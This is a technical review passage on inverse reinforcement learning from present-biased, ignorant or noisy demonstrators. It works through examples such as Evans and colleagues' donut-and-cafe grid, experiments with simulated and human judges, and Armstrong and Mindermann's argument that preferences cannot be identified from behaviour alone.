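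*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a different case of misspecification, in which a demonstrator is observed under several sets of transition probabilities. It assumes that a single reward function close to the true one explains the behaviour in all of them. A wrong noise level can satisfy this assumption because it rescales the rewards. The resulting loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in the noise level.

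A wrong discount function generally does not fit this assumption, because the rewards that compensate for it change with the environment. For example, suppose a learner models the naive planner as an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, with the reward for going home fixed at 0. It infers a reward of +1 for buying from the original gym, but about −0.03 from the gym with the ten-step wait. No single value fits both, so comparing environments could at least reveal that something in the learner's model is wrong.

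## Inferring what an ignorant and inconsistent agent wants

A learner that cannot identify the true reward function can still estimate how probable each candidate is. Evans and colleagues take this approach without assuming that the learner knows how the demonstrator plans. Their learner considers many possible demonstrators, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how they discount and how reliably they choose. It then calculates how well each one explains the observed choices. The idea goes back to Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*.

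### A planner with a delay counter

Evans and colleagues call rewards utilities. Their agents are Boltzmann-rational, but with a counter d that records how many steps ahead of the present the agent is thinking:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s', a', d + 1)]

Here C(a; s, d) is the probability of choosing action a in state s when that choice is d steps away, and U(s, a) is the utility of the action itself. E is the average over the next state s' and the action a' that the agent expects to take there. The counter d is 0 when the agent really acts and goes up by one with each step it imagines.

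Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict their later action a'. A naive agent draws it from C(s', d + 1), assuming that its later self will still measure delay from today. A sophisticated agent draws it from C(s', 0), correctly predicting that its later self will measure delay from that later moment. Both types discount the resulting utilities from today.

In the gym example with k = 1 and α = 1, exercising is worth 2 more than going home from the viewpoint of the start. A naive agent therefore expects to exercise 88 percent of the time and values buying at −1 + 0.88 × 2 = 0.76. After it joins, the counter restarts and it exercises only 27 percent of the time, as a sophisticated agent would have predicted.

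As a side effect, the counter makes naive agents expect their distant choices to be more random than they will be, even if nothing tempts them. Suppose one option is better than another by 1, with k = 1 and α = 1. At the time of the choice, the agent will pick the better option 73 percent of the time. Nine steps earlier, it discounts the difference to 0.1, so a naive agent expects to pick the better option only 52 percent of the time.

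### Agents who are wrong about the world

An agent may also be ignorant. Instead of knowing the state of the world, it has a probability p(s) for each possible state, and it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it makes an observation o:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s)

Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a noodle shop is open. From far away they see a sign that seems to say "closed", and they know they read such signs correctly 80 percent of the time. Their probability that the shop is open falls to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69 percent, so they may well keep walking towards it.

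Expected utility is now an average over the states that the agent considers possible. When the agent imagines later steps, it also imagines what it might observe there and how it would respond, so it can choose a route partly to find out whether a shop is open.

Ignorance and inconsistency can both keep people from getting what they want, but they call for different help. Someone who walks to a shop without knowing it is closed needs information, while someone who gives in to temptation may already know everything relevant.

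### The walk to the vegetarian cafe

The main example is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point than D2. D2 is beside the shortest route to the cafe, and a longer route avoids it.

The agent receives an immediate utility on arriving at a restaurant and a delayed utility one step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose donuts have utilities of 10 and then −10, and the cafe has −10 and then 20, so the cafe is better by 10 in total. The table gives the value of each plan at the start, with k = 1 and one possible set of distances.

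| Plan | Steps to arrival | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Go to D1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Go to D2 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Cafe by the short route | 7 | 0.97 |
| Cafe by the long route | 9 | 0.82 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the short route. When she is one step from D2 and three steps from the cafe, the donut is worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 and the cafe −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.5, so she goes to D2 and eats a donut. An optimal agent with full knowledge would never take this walk, because it would go to the cafe if it preferred the cafe and to D1 if it preferred a donut.

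Beth has the same utilities but is sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end at D2, which is worth only 0.24 to her, so she takes the long route. If that route were closed, she would go straight to D1.

The delayed utilities are important for explaining Beth's detour. Suppose each restaurant had only an immediate utility. With these distances and k = 1, Beth would prefer taking the long route to the cafe over going to D1 only if the cafe were worth more than twice as much as a donut (the weights are 1/10 for the cafe and 1/5 for D1). But then she could walk past D2 without giving in (the weights there are 1/4 for the cafe and 1/2 for D2), and she would not need the detour.

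If the learner considers only temptation and random error, it can infer quite a lot from Alice's walk. She must like the cafe enough to set out for it, but not so much that she can resist D2. With the other numbers fixed, the cafe's delayed utility has to be between about 14 and 21. Evans and colleagues find the same pattern in their own grid, where the learner concludes either that Alice is naive and moderately prefers the cafe, or that her choices are very noisy.

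The learner can also infer something about k from Beth's walk. If the cafe's utility is low, no value of k explains the walk well, because she would have gone straight for a donut. If the cafe's utility is very high, k must be high too, since otherwise she could have taken the short route with no risk of stopping for a donut.

If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known this, the same walk has another explanation. She may have been heading for noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the cafe. This is likely only if she believed the shop was open and liked noodles a lot. If she believed it was closed, we can't infer from her walk how much she likes noodles.

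### Inferring everything at once

The learner describes each possible demonstrator by their utilities U, initial beliefs p(s), type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), discount constant k and noise parameter α. Writing θ for the whole description, it applies Bayes' rule once more:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

The first factor on the right comes from the choice rule. Evans and colleagues use a prior P(θ) in which the components are independent and each is uniform over a bounded interval. They replace each continuous quantity with a grid of values and calculate the result for every combination. The agents are short programs in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models. In each program, one function computes the agent's plan, another predicts the agent's own later choices, and the two functions call each other.

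The learner computes the probability that the demonstrator prefers the cafe by adding up the probabilities of all the descriptions in which the cafe has a higher total utility than donuts. This can give a different answer from counting choices. In one of the paper's examples, the demonstrator eats donuts in the first and third of three episodes and takes Beth's long route to the cafe in the second. The learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the demonstrator prefers the cafe. A learner that does not allow for inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise, which also makes it very uncertain about future choices.

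A made-up example shows how eating two donuts can be weaker evidence of what an agent wants than one detour to the cafe. Suppose only two kinds of agent are possible. The first likes donuts, is consistent, and has a prior probability of 95 percent. It eats donuts in the first and third episodes with probability 0.9 each, but makes the detour with probability only 0.02. The second prefers the cafe, is sophisticated, and has a prior probability of 5 percent. It gives in with probability 0.8 in each donut episode and makes the detour with probability 0.6. Multiplying each prior by the probabilities of the three choices gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0154 for the first kind and 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0192 for the second, so the second now has a probability of 56 percent.

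The result depends heavily on how much noise the learner expects. If a donut lover has only a 0.01 probability of taking the long walk, the 56 percent rises to 71 percent. Evans and colleagues likewise report that the 0.59 rises as they make high noise less likely in the prior.

A probability of 0.59 is weak evidence for the cafe. The paper reports a 95 percent interval of ±0.05 without explaining its source, which is odd because summing over a fixed grid gives an exact answer. The contrast with the other learner is more informative, since the two learners reach opposite conclusions from the same three episodes.

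### What human judges made of the same walks

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check the inferences against their true preferences. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks, reasoning that people are good at judging what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested the agent preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, these were giving in to temptation, wanting variety, preferring donuts, and the cafe being too far away. For Beth, they were avoiding temptation, wanting variety, liking the walk, and wanting to try the noodle shop. Giving in to temptation got the highest average rating for Alice, and avoiding it got the highest for Beth.

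This supports the claim that people find temptation a natural explanation, but the design made that explanation easier to choose. The earlier episodes had already suggested what the agent liked, and the assumption that the agent had accurate knowledge ruled out false beliefs. The judges also chose from a list, although the researchers took its options from the most common explanations that people wrote in a pilot study.

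In the second experiment, the judges, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, saw no earlier episodes and did not know whether the agent had accurate beliefs. In Alice's case the two donut stores could differ in quality, and in Beth's case the noodle shop was closed. The judges wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". For comparison, the researchers calculated each walk's probability under the corresponding assumptions, for example that Alice thought the probability of D1 being open was below 0.15, or that Beth thought the probability of the noodle shop being open was above 0.85.

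The three highest-scoring categories were the same for people and the model on both walks. This is not a demanding test, since there were only four categories, one of them "other". False beliefs and preferences also scored above temptation for both people and the model. Evans and colleagues explain that temptation produces these walks only for a narrow range of utilities, so even a naive or sophisticated agent would seldom take them.

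The third experiment used the three episodes with two donut meals and one cafe meal. Of 50 people, 54 percent inferred that the agent preferred the cafe, which Evans and colleagues compare with the learner's 0.59. They report a 95 percent interval of ±7 points, which already includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the interval should be about ±14 points, since 7 is roughly the standard error. The result is therefore not evidence that most people would infer a preference for the cafe, but it does suggest that many people don't simply count meals.

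The two numbers also measure different things, since 59 percent is a probability and 54 percent is the share of judges who chose the cafe. If all 50 judges had thought the cafe was 59 percent likely to be the favourite, and each had named the likelier option, they would all have chosen the cafe. A 54 percent share could come from judges who were nearly certain but disagreed with each other.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the judges in the third experiment recognised the long route as an attempt to avoid temptation, as those in the first two did. But in the second experiment, which also gave no earlier episodes, temptation was not the leading explanation. Some of the 54 percent may have chosen the cafe for other reasons, for example because they assumed that anyone who walks so far to eat somewhere must like it.

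Agreement with human judges shows that the learner's inferences resemble common sense, but they could still be wrong, because people and the learner could share the same mistake about why others act as they do. The agreement also isn't evidence for hyperbolic discounting over other accounts of temptation, since a judge who writes that the donut was too tempting hasn't described the shape of a discount function. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

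### Procrastinators and other bounded agents

Companion work by Evans and colleagues applies the same method to promises. An agent can offer to comment on a friend's paper, which will be submitted in eight days. Doing the work reduces the agent's utility by 1, each day of having promised without doing it reduces utility by a tiny amount, and each day remaining after the work is done adds R. The agent promises immediately but never does the work.

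An agent that doesn't discount would do the work if R were above about 1/6, since it can collect R on six days. A learner that assumes such an agent therefore infers that R is low and that the agent is very noisy, because an agent with a low R and little noise would not have promised. If R is above about 0.41, a naive agent with k = 1 makes the promise, expecting to do the work tomorrow. But each day, doing the work tomorrow instead of today saves 1/2 in discounted effort and loses only R/2 in discounted benefit, so the agent delays for any R below about 1. The friend could therefore matter several times more to the agent than the first learner infers. When Evans and colleagues let the learner consider both kinds of agent, its estimate of R rises but stays low.

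*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, includes a version in which the agent waits eight times and then does the work at the last opportunity. Doing the work lowers the agent's utility by 1, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the reward. One learner assumes that the agent doesn't discount, while the other also considers that it may be a naive hyperbolic discounter. Both infer the reward and the amount of noise.

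Just before the last opportunity, the first learner is almost certain that the reward is less than the cost of the work, and it assigns a probability of 0.005 to the agent doing it. The second assigns about 0.2. When the agent does the work, the first learner switches to inferring that the reward is large and the agent extremely noisy. The second raises its estimate of the reward but barely changes its estimate of the noise.

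A naive agent with k = 2 and a reward of 4 can behave this way without any noise. On the first day, working at once is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so the agent waits. It waits every day until the last for the same reason. By then the reward has fallen to 3.2 and it can no longer wait, so it does the work, because working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 and not working is worth 0.

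The book also combines ignorance with short-sightedness. An agent repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives chocolate and an untried one, which it believes has a 30 percent chance of always giving champagne (worth 20 to it) and otherwise gives nothing. The agent takes the chocolate. If it plans optimally over two rounds, chocolate must be worth more than about 9 to it, since otherwise it would have tried the other option. Over ten rounds, what it learned from trying that option would be useful for longer, so the same choice implies that chocolate is worth more than about 16. An agent that looks only one round ahead takes the chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6. A learner that allows for such agents is therefore less likely to infer that someone who never tries anything new places a high value on what they already have.

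Other agents in the companion work estimate risks by imagining a limited number of outcomes. If the risk of disaster is 1 percent, a hiker who imagines ten outcomes has about a 90 percent chance of imagining no disaster. A hiker who takes a dangerous path may therefore have overlooked the danger rather than accepted it for the sake of the view.

### An assistant that plans around the bias

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a later system that uses an explicit model of present bias to decide how to help. A simulated person rides in an autonomous car on a variant of the restaurant grid. The person has asked to go to the vegan restaurant but can take over the steering at any time, for example to stop for a doughnut. Taking over carries a penalty, so the person does it only if their own best action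 seems better than the car's by more than that penalty, and they assume that the car will follow their wishes from then on.

The car knows neither the person's discount constant k nor the cost of taking over, and infers both from when the person intervenes. The results depend on both quantities:

- If k is 0.5 or less, the person agrees with the car about the short route and never intervenes.
- If k is 2 or more and the cost is 0.2 or less, the person always stops for the doughnut, and the car learns that it cannot prevent this.
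- If k is 2 or more and the cost is between 0.21 and 0.4, the person rejects the short route but accepts a detour that takes two more steps and avoids the shop.
- If the cost is above 0.4, the car can take the short route whatever k is.

In the third case, the car first tries the short route. After the person takes over, the car updates its beliefs and uses the detour in later episodes.

The detour works because the person evaluates it while the doughnut is still far away. In the grid with Alice and Beth, suppose the detour begins two steps from the start, at a point where the cafe is five steps away directly and seven by the detour. With k = 7.5, the value that Çelikok and colleagues use in their main test, a naive person loses only 0.03 by accepting the detour there. One step from D2, the same person would lose 0.33 by going on to the cafe. A person with a takeover cost of 0.2 would therefore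 accept the detour but not the short route.

This inference problem is easier than the one Evans and colleagues set, because the car is given how much each restaurant is worth to the person and has to infer only the bias and the cost of taking over. The experiment therefore does not test whether a system can separate the bias from the preferences. The people are also simulated and follow the model that the car assumes.

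The person simulated by Çelikok and colleagues is not exactly a naive hyperbolic discounter, because of how they calculate hyperbolic values. They use the fact that 1/(1 + kt) is a weighted average of exponential discount functions λ^t, with λ between 0 and 1. For a fixed plan, the same average of its exponentially discounted values gives its hyperbolic value. But they average the values of the best plan for each λ, and the best plan can change with λ. In the gym example with k = 1, this method values buying a membership at 1.76, whereas a naive planner values it at 1. The method gives a higher value because it counts the benefits of exercising at high λ but assumes the person goes home at low λ, although a person can do only one of these.

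### Limits of writing the bias down

Checking every combination of values is feasible only for very small problems. With three restaurants, there are ten unknown quantities: two utilities for each restaurant, k, α and two uncertain beliefs. If each can take five values, there are nearly 10 million possible agents of each type, and the learner has to work out a plan for every one. Çelikok and colleagues reduce the work by grouping values of k and the takeover cost that lead to the same behaviour, which leaves six classes of people to distinguish. But observing the person cannot narrow down the values within a class.

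Even a uniform prior affects the conclusion through its range. With the utilities used for Alice, and ignoring noise, she stops at D2 for any k above about 0.87. If the prior on k is uniform between 0 and 1, 13 percent of naive agents with these utilities would behave as she did, compared with 78 percent if it is uniform between 0 and 4. Her walk is therefore six times stronger evidence for temptation under the wider prior. More observations of the same kind would not always remove this dependence, because when several reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, observing that behaviour does not change their relative probabilities.

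The learner can also find only the biases included in its model. It does not consider the resolute planners that Skalse and Abate define, for example. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) explains temptation differently, using two decision systems in one person. Its impulsive system can anticipate later consequences, whereas many earlier models of this kind assumed that the impulsive system values only immediate rewards. Such a person might also stop for a donut on the way to the cafe, and a learner without this model would have to attribute the stop to hyperbolic discounting, false beliefs or noise.

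*What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the word "bias" covers different kinds of mathematical object, and that none of the author's many toy models seems universal. If so, a list of hand-written biases may never be complete, however long it gets. Each addition would also worsen the problem of competing explanations, because it gives the learner another way to account for the same choices. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, starts from the claim that a person's biases and preferences contain more information than their behaviour. On this view, the learner needs another source of information to separate the two. In the model of Evans and colleagues, part of this information comes from the prior and the choice of which agents to include.

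## Experiments on ignoring, assuming and learning the bias

A learner can ignore a demonstrator's biases by treating the demonstrator as noisily rational, assume one particular bias, or learn from data how the demonstrator plans.

Ignoring people's biases is still the usual choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach treats every departure from the reward function as random noise of uniform strength.

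To measure the error each strategy causes, researchers need to know the true reward function, which they don't know for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people what they want would not solve this problem, because an experimenter would have to know their biases to interpret the answers. Most experiments therefore use simulated demonstrators.

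### Simulating the biases

A rational planner can work out the value of each state by repeatedly applying the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max_a E[ R(s, a, s') + γV(s') ]

Chan and colleagues create biased demonstrators by changing one part of this formula at a time:

- A Boltzmann demonstrator replaces the maximum with an average that favours better actions.
- An optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a demonstrator with an illusion of control underestimates how random the outcomes are.
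- A loss-averse demonstrator gives losses extra weight and is less sensitive to differences between large rewards.
- An "extremal" demonstrator cares about the most intense moment of an experience rather than the total.
- Three short-sighted demonstrators use a lower γ, plan only h steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically.

The hyperbolic demonstrator computes values with (R + V)/(1 + kV) instead of R + γV. A single reward r that is t steps away is then worth r/(1 + krt). This is the usual hyperbola with a discount constant of kr instead of k, so the demonstrator discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones, whereas Thaler's subjects discounted small rewards more steeply.

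The change also removes preference reversals. The reciprocal of the value is 1/r + kt, so delaying two rewards by a day adds k to both reciprocals and doesn't change their order. A demonstrator that prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow will also prefer 100 in 30 days to 110 in 31. Lowering γ causes no reversals either, so only the short-sighted demonstrator that plans h steps ahead can abandon a plan. The experiments are therefore more informative about impatience than about time inconsistency.

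The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Leaving any of three states gave a reward, and each of these three rewards could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. The error measure was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. Log loss is about 4.2 if the learner gives all 64 functions equal probability, and 0 if it gives the true one a probability of 1.

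### Why a biased demonstrator can reveal more

When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias exactly and saw 30 steps of behaviour, it did better than with a perfectly rational demonstrator for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. This is possible because a rational demonstrator often behaves the same way under many different reward functions.

Suppose someone is one step from a donut shop and five steps from a cafe. The cafe is worth 4 to them, and the donut is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. A far-sighted person with γ = 0.99 walks on to the cafe in all four cases, so the learner finds out nothing about the donut's value. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the cafe at 4/6 and the donut at half its worth, so they stop only if the donut is worth 2 or 3. A learner that knows k can therefore rule out two of the four donut values from a single observation.

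The table shows the average log loss in this example. In the last row, the learner wrongly assumes a noisily rational demonstrator with γ = 0.99 and α = 10.

| Demonstrator | Learner's model | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | None | 1.39 |
| Far-sighted | Correct | 1.39 |
| Hyperbolic | Correct | 0.69 |
| Hyperbolic | Noisily rational | 3.17 |

Chan and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 5 × 5 grid with a hole. A rational demonstrator walked round the hole to a reward of 4 whether a second reward was worth 0 or 1. A demonstrator that planned five steps ahead went for the second reward when it was worth 1.

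They also simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible weights on keeping to a target speed. The learner's log loss was 1.383 when the driver planned seven steps ahead, 0.824 for five steps and 0.690 for three. Guessing among four equally likely weights gives 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing about the weight from the driver that planned seven steps ahead. That driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight, while the other two went off the road to overtake if the weight was high enough. Their log losses are almost exactly what a learner would get if one of the four weights led to overtaking at five steps and two did at three.

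Comparing biased demonstrators with a perfectly rational one makes bias look more helpful than it would in ordinary IRL, which usually assumes some noise. Noise is informative because how often a noisy demonstrator picks one action over another depends on how much better that action is, while a perfectly rational demonstrator's choices show only which action is better. In the random environments, the Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 10 was the third most informative, behind an optimist and a demonstrator that overestimated randomness. Chan and colleagues also used the best strength of each bias in their statistical comparison, and many other strengths made inference worse.

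### The cost of wrongly assuming rationality

Chan and colleagues found that a learner that modelled a biased demonstrator as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The harm from the wrong model was much larger than the differences in performance between correctly modelled biases.

The donut example shows how this happens. If the donut is worth 2, the hyperbolic discounter stops for it. The learner that assumes γ = 0.99 gives this choice a low probability under every possibility, but the highest if the donut is worth 3. With α = 10, it becomes almost certain that the donut is worth 3 and gives the true value a probability of about 0.00005, which gives a log loss of 9.9. The errors come from the learner's confidence in its model of the noise, and a learner that also inferred α would probably be less certain.

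An approximate model of the bias may be enough to avoid the errors that come from ignoring it. In many of the experiments, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner that confused the two simpler kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor γ and a limited number of planning steps, also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. In the donut example, any assumed k between 1/3 and 3 leads to the same correct conclusion.

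This does not contradict the theorem that any error in γ can make the inferred reward badly wrong, because the theorem allows every possible reward function. The learner chose from 64 reward functions in the random environments and from four in the donut example. With so few candidates, only a fairly large error in the discount constant changes the inferred reward.

Log loss is also a poor measure of how harmful a mistake is. The learner that wrongly infers a value of 3 for the donut still has the right value of 4 for the cafe, so if it planned at γ = 0.99, it would correctly go to the cafe despite its error about the donut.

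### Learning how the demonstrator plans

Assuming a particular bias is risky if the demonstrator has a different one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

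Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planning method instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network is differentiable, meaning the learner can calculate how a small change in any input or internal weight would change the policy. If the rewards are known, the learner can adjust the weights until the network plans like the demonstrator. It can then hold the weights fixed and adjust unknown rewards until the network reproduces the demonstrator's policy.

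Both versions of the method assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They need a further assumption to get started:

- One version assumes that the learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 demonstrated policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards for 1,000 others.
- The other assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal planners, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the real demonstrator.

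Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators moving around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. The demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated or myopic planners, or planners that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types had a noise-free and a Boltzmann version, for a total of twelve. The naive and sophisticated planners follow the model of Evans and colleagues, so they can change their minds on the way to a reward.

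The score was the true reward that an optimal planner would earn using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The exact planner in the last column replaces the neural network with a standard planning calculation and assumes that the demonstrator is optimal.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisily rational | Network learns, some known rewards | Network learns, no known rewards | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
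|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Noisy optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner beats both fixed assumptions. But without known rewards, most of this advantage comes from adapting to the demonstrator's noise. A learner that assumed optimality for the six noise-free demonstrators and noisy rationality for the six noisy ones would average 85.7 percent, almost as much as the 86.4 percent from learning the planner. For noisy naive and sophisticated planners, learning without known rewards was no better overall than assuming noisy rationality.

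Known rewards raised the result for those same planners from about 76 percent under the noisily rational assumption to almost 99 percent. This is good evidence that a learner can correct for present bias after seeing how it affects behaviour in tasks with known rewards. However, the learner needed thousands of such tasks, and nobody has a comparable record of a real person's choices and true rewards.

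The neural network is a less accurate planner than the exact calculation. When the demonstrators were noise-free naive planners, the exact planner earned 96.1 percent even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal, while the network that had learned about the bias earned 91.1 percent. The exact planner's score was only two percentage points lower than with an optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where it is, and the learner can then do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying.

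The data made this easier, because the learner saw what the demonstrator would do from every square, including those next to the best one. Someone who stops at every donut shop on the way might never show an observer that they would stay at the cafe. The measure also ignores errors in the rewards of other squares if they don't affect the best plan. Zatezalo (2023), in *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, examined the recovered rewards directly. The study used maximum entropy IRL on simulated naive and sophisticated planners in a 6 × 6 grid and reported considerable effects from both biases.

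Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner with the correct hyperbolic model, so their results do not show how much a correct assumption would help. They conclude that learners need a middle ground between a fully flexible planner and a fixed model of bias. Chan and colleagues support this with their finding that assuming the right type of bias can be enough. For example, a learner could assume present bias and estimate its strength together with the rewards.

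### Why the learner needs an assumption

Shah and colleagues also left out the initial training on optimal planners, so the network started without a model of good planning. The average result fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 71 percent of the naive planner's actions, compared with 62 percent for the version with the initial training. The network had apparently learned to reproduce the behaviour without using the inferred rewards in any sensible way.

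*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why this can happen. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. For every reward function and every policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. So if the learner knows nothing about the planner, it can't infer anything about the reward function from behaviour.

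More data cannot help, even from many environments, because the planner can be any rule. Whatever a system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

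- The person has no preferences and follows a fixed list of actions.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding a few instructions to the shortest program that explains the behaviour can make it calculate the person's policy and then present that policy as a fixed list or as a set of rewards. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

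This does not yet show that simplicity favours the absurd explanations. If the true explanation were the shortest and an absurd one needed ten more bits, a standard simplicity prior would make the absurd one about a thousand times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true explanation to be much longer than the absurd ones, which they only conjecture. They argue that it would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational. These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but the shortest way to generate human behaviour might still be to calculate it from people's real goals and biases.

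The argument about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture. If a person's behaviour fits maximising R with certain biases, it also fits minimising −R with the same biases. Switching between these two explanations hardly changes the length of the program that describes them, so simplicity gives the learner almost no reason to prefer either explanation.

### A strong taste or steep discounting

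Present bias gives a less extreme case. Suppose the person one step from the donut shop stops there, and the cafe is again worth 4. Donuts may be worth 5 to them, with no discounting. Or donuts may be worth only 2 and they discount hyperbolically with k = 1, so that from there the donut is worth 1 and the cafe 0.67. A system that inferred the first explanation would bring them donuts, while one that inferred the second might help them reach the cafe. If the learner has only seen choices made near the shop, a preference for simplicity favours the first explanation, because it needs no discount constant.

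Choices made from further away can distinguish these two people. Ten steps from the donut shop and 14 from the cafe, the person with the strong taste still heads for the donuts, while the hyperbolic discounter values the donut at 0.18 and the cafe at 0.27, and so heads for the cafe.

But a third explanation fits both choices. Perhaps donuts are worth 4 to the person and the cafe only 2, but out of guilt they count treats at half their true value and healthy food at double, then discount the adjusted values hyperbolically with k = 1. This person compares the same numbers as the hyperbolic discounter at every distance, so the two always make the same choices, and even the same random errors. The learner can reject this explanation only by assuming that people do not misjudge food like this.

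Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. Shah and colleagues' assumptions play the same role, and each has a weakness when the demonstrator is present-biased. If the person usually gives in to temptation, assuming that they are close to optimal favours the conclusion that they prefer donuts. Known rewards from other tasks can reveal how someone discounts in those tasks, but this helps only if they discount the same way in the new task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

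### Tests with people

Few tests use real people, and no experiment yet seems to have given time-inconsistent people known rewards and checked which of the three strategies recovers those rewards. Recent work with human data mostly tests whether a model predicts behaviour or agrees with some other measurement of the person.

Kim and colleagues' limited-horizon models predicted road crossing and driving better than standard IRL. They also compared the inferred planning depths with participants' questionnaire scores. On the highway, people who scored higher for motor impulsivity shifted more towards deeper planning when another car was close. In the road-crossing task, more impulsive people tended to shift towards shallower planning near vehicles, but this result was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.08). People whose planning depth varied less were more anxious, but this association also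 became too weak to rule out chance after the researchers controlled for task scores. These results are at best modest evidence that the inferred depth measures something about the person. Participants also completed a delay-discounting task, which would more directly check how they weigh the future, but the researchers' two hypotheses concerned anxiety and impulsivity.

A problem like the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe also arises in practice. It can be hard to tell bias from good reasoning in data on how people learn from experience, rather than how they discount. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted two kinds of model to people's choices in an earlier experiment. In one, people have a confirmation bias, and in the other they update their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule. Both fitted the choices fairly well, although the Bayesian model described most participants better.

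Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers the models' preferences from their choices in games, allowing for discounting, noise, one-step-ahead planning and a tendency to repeat the last action. As with people, the models' true preferences are unknown.

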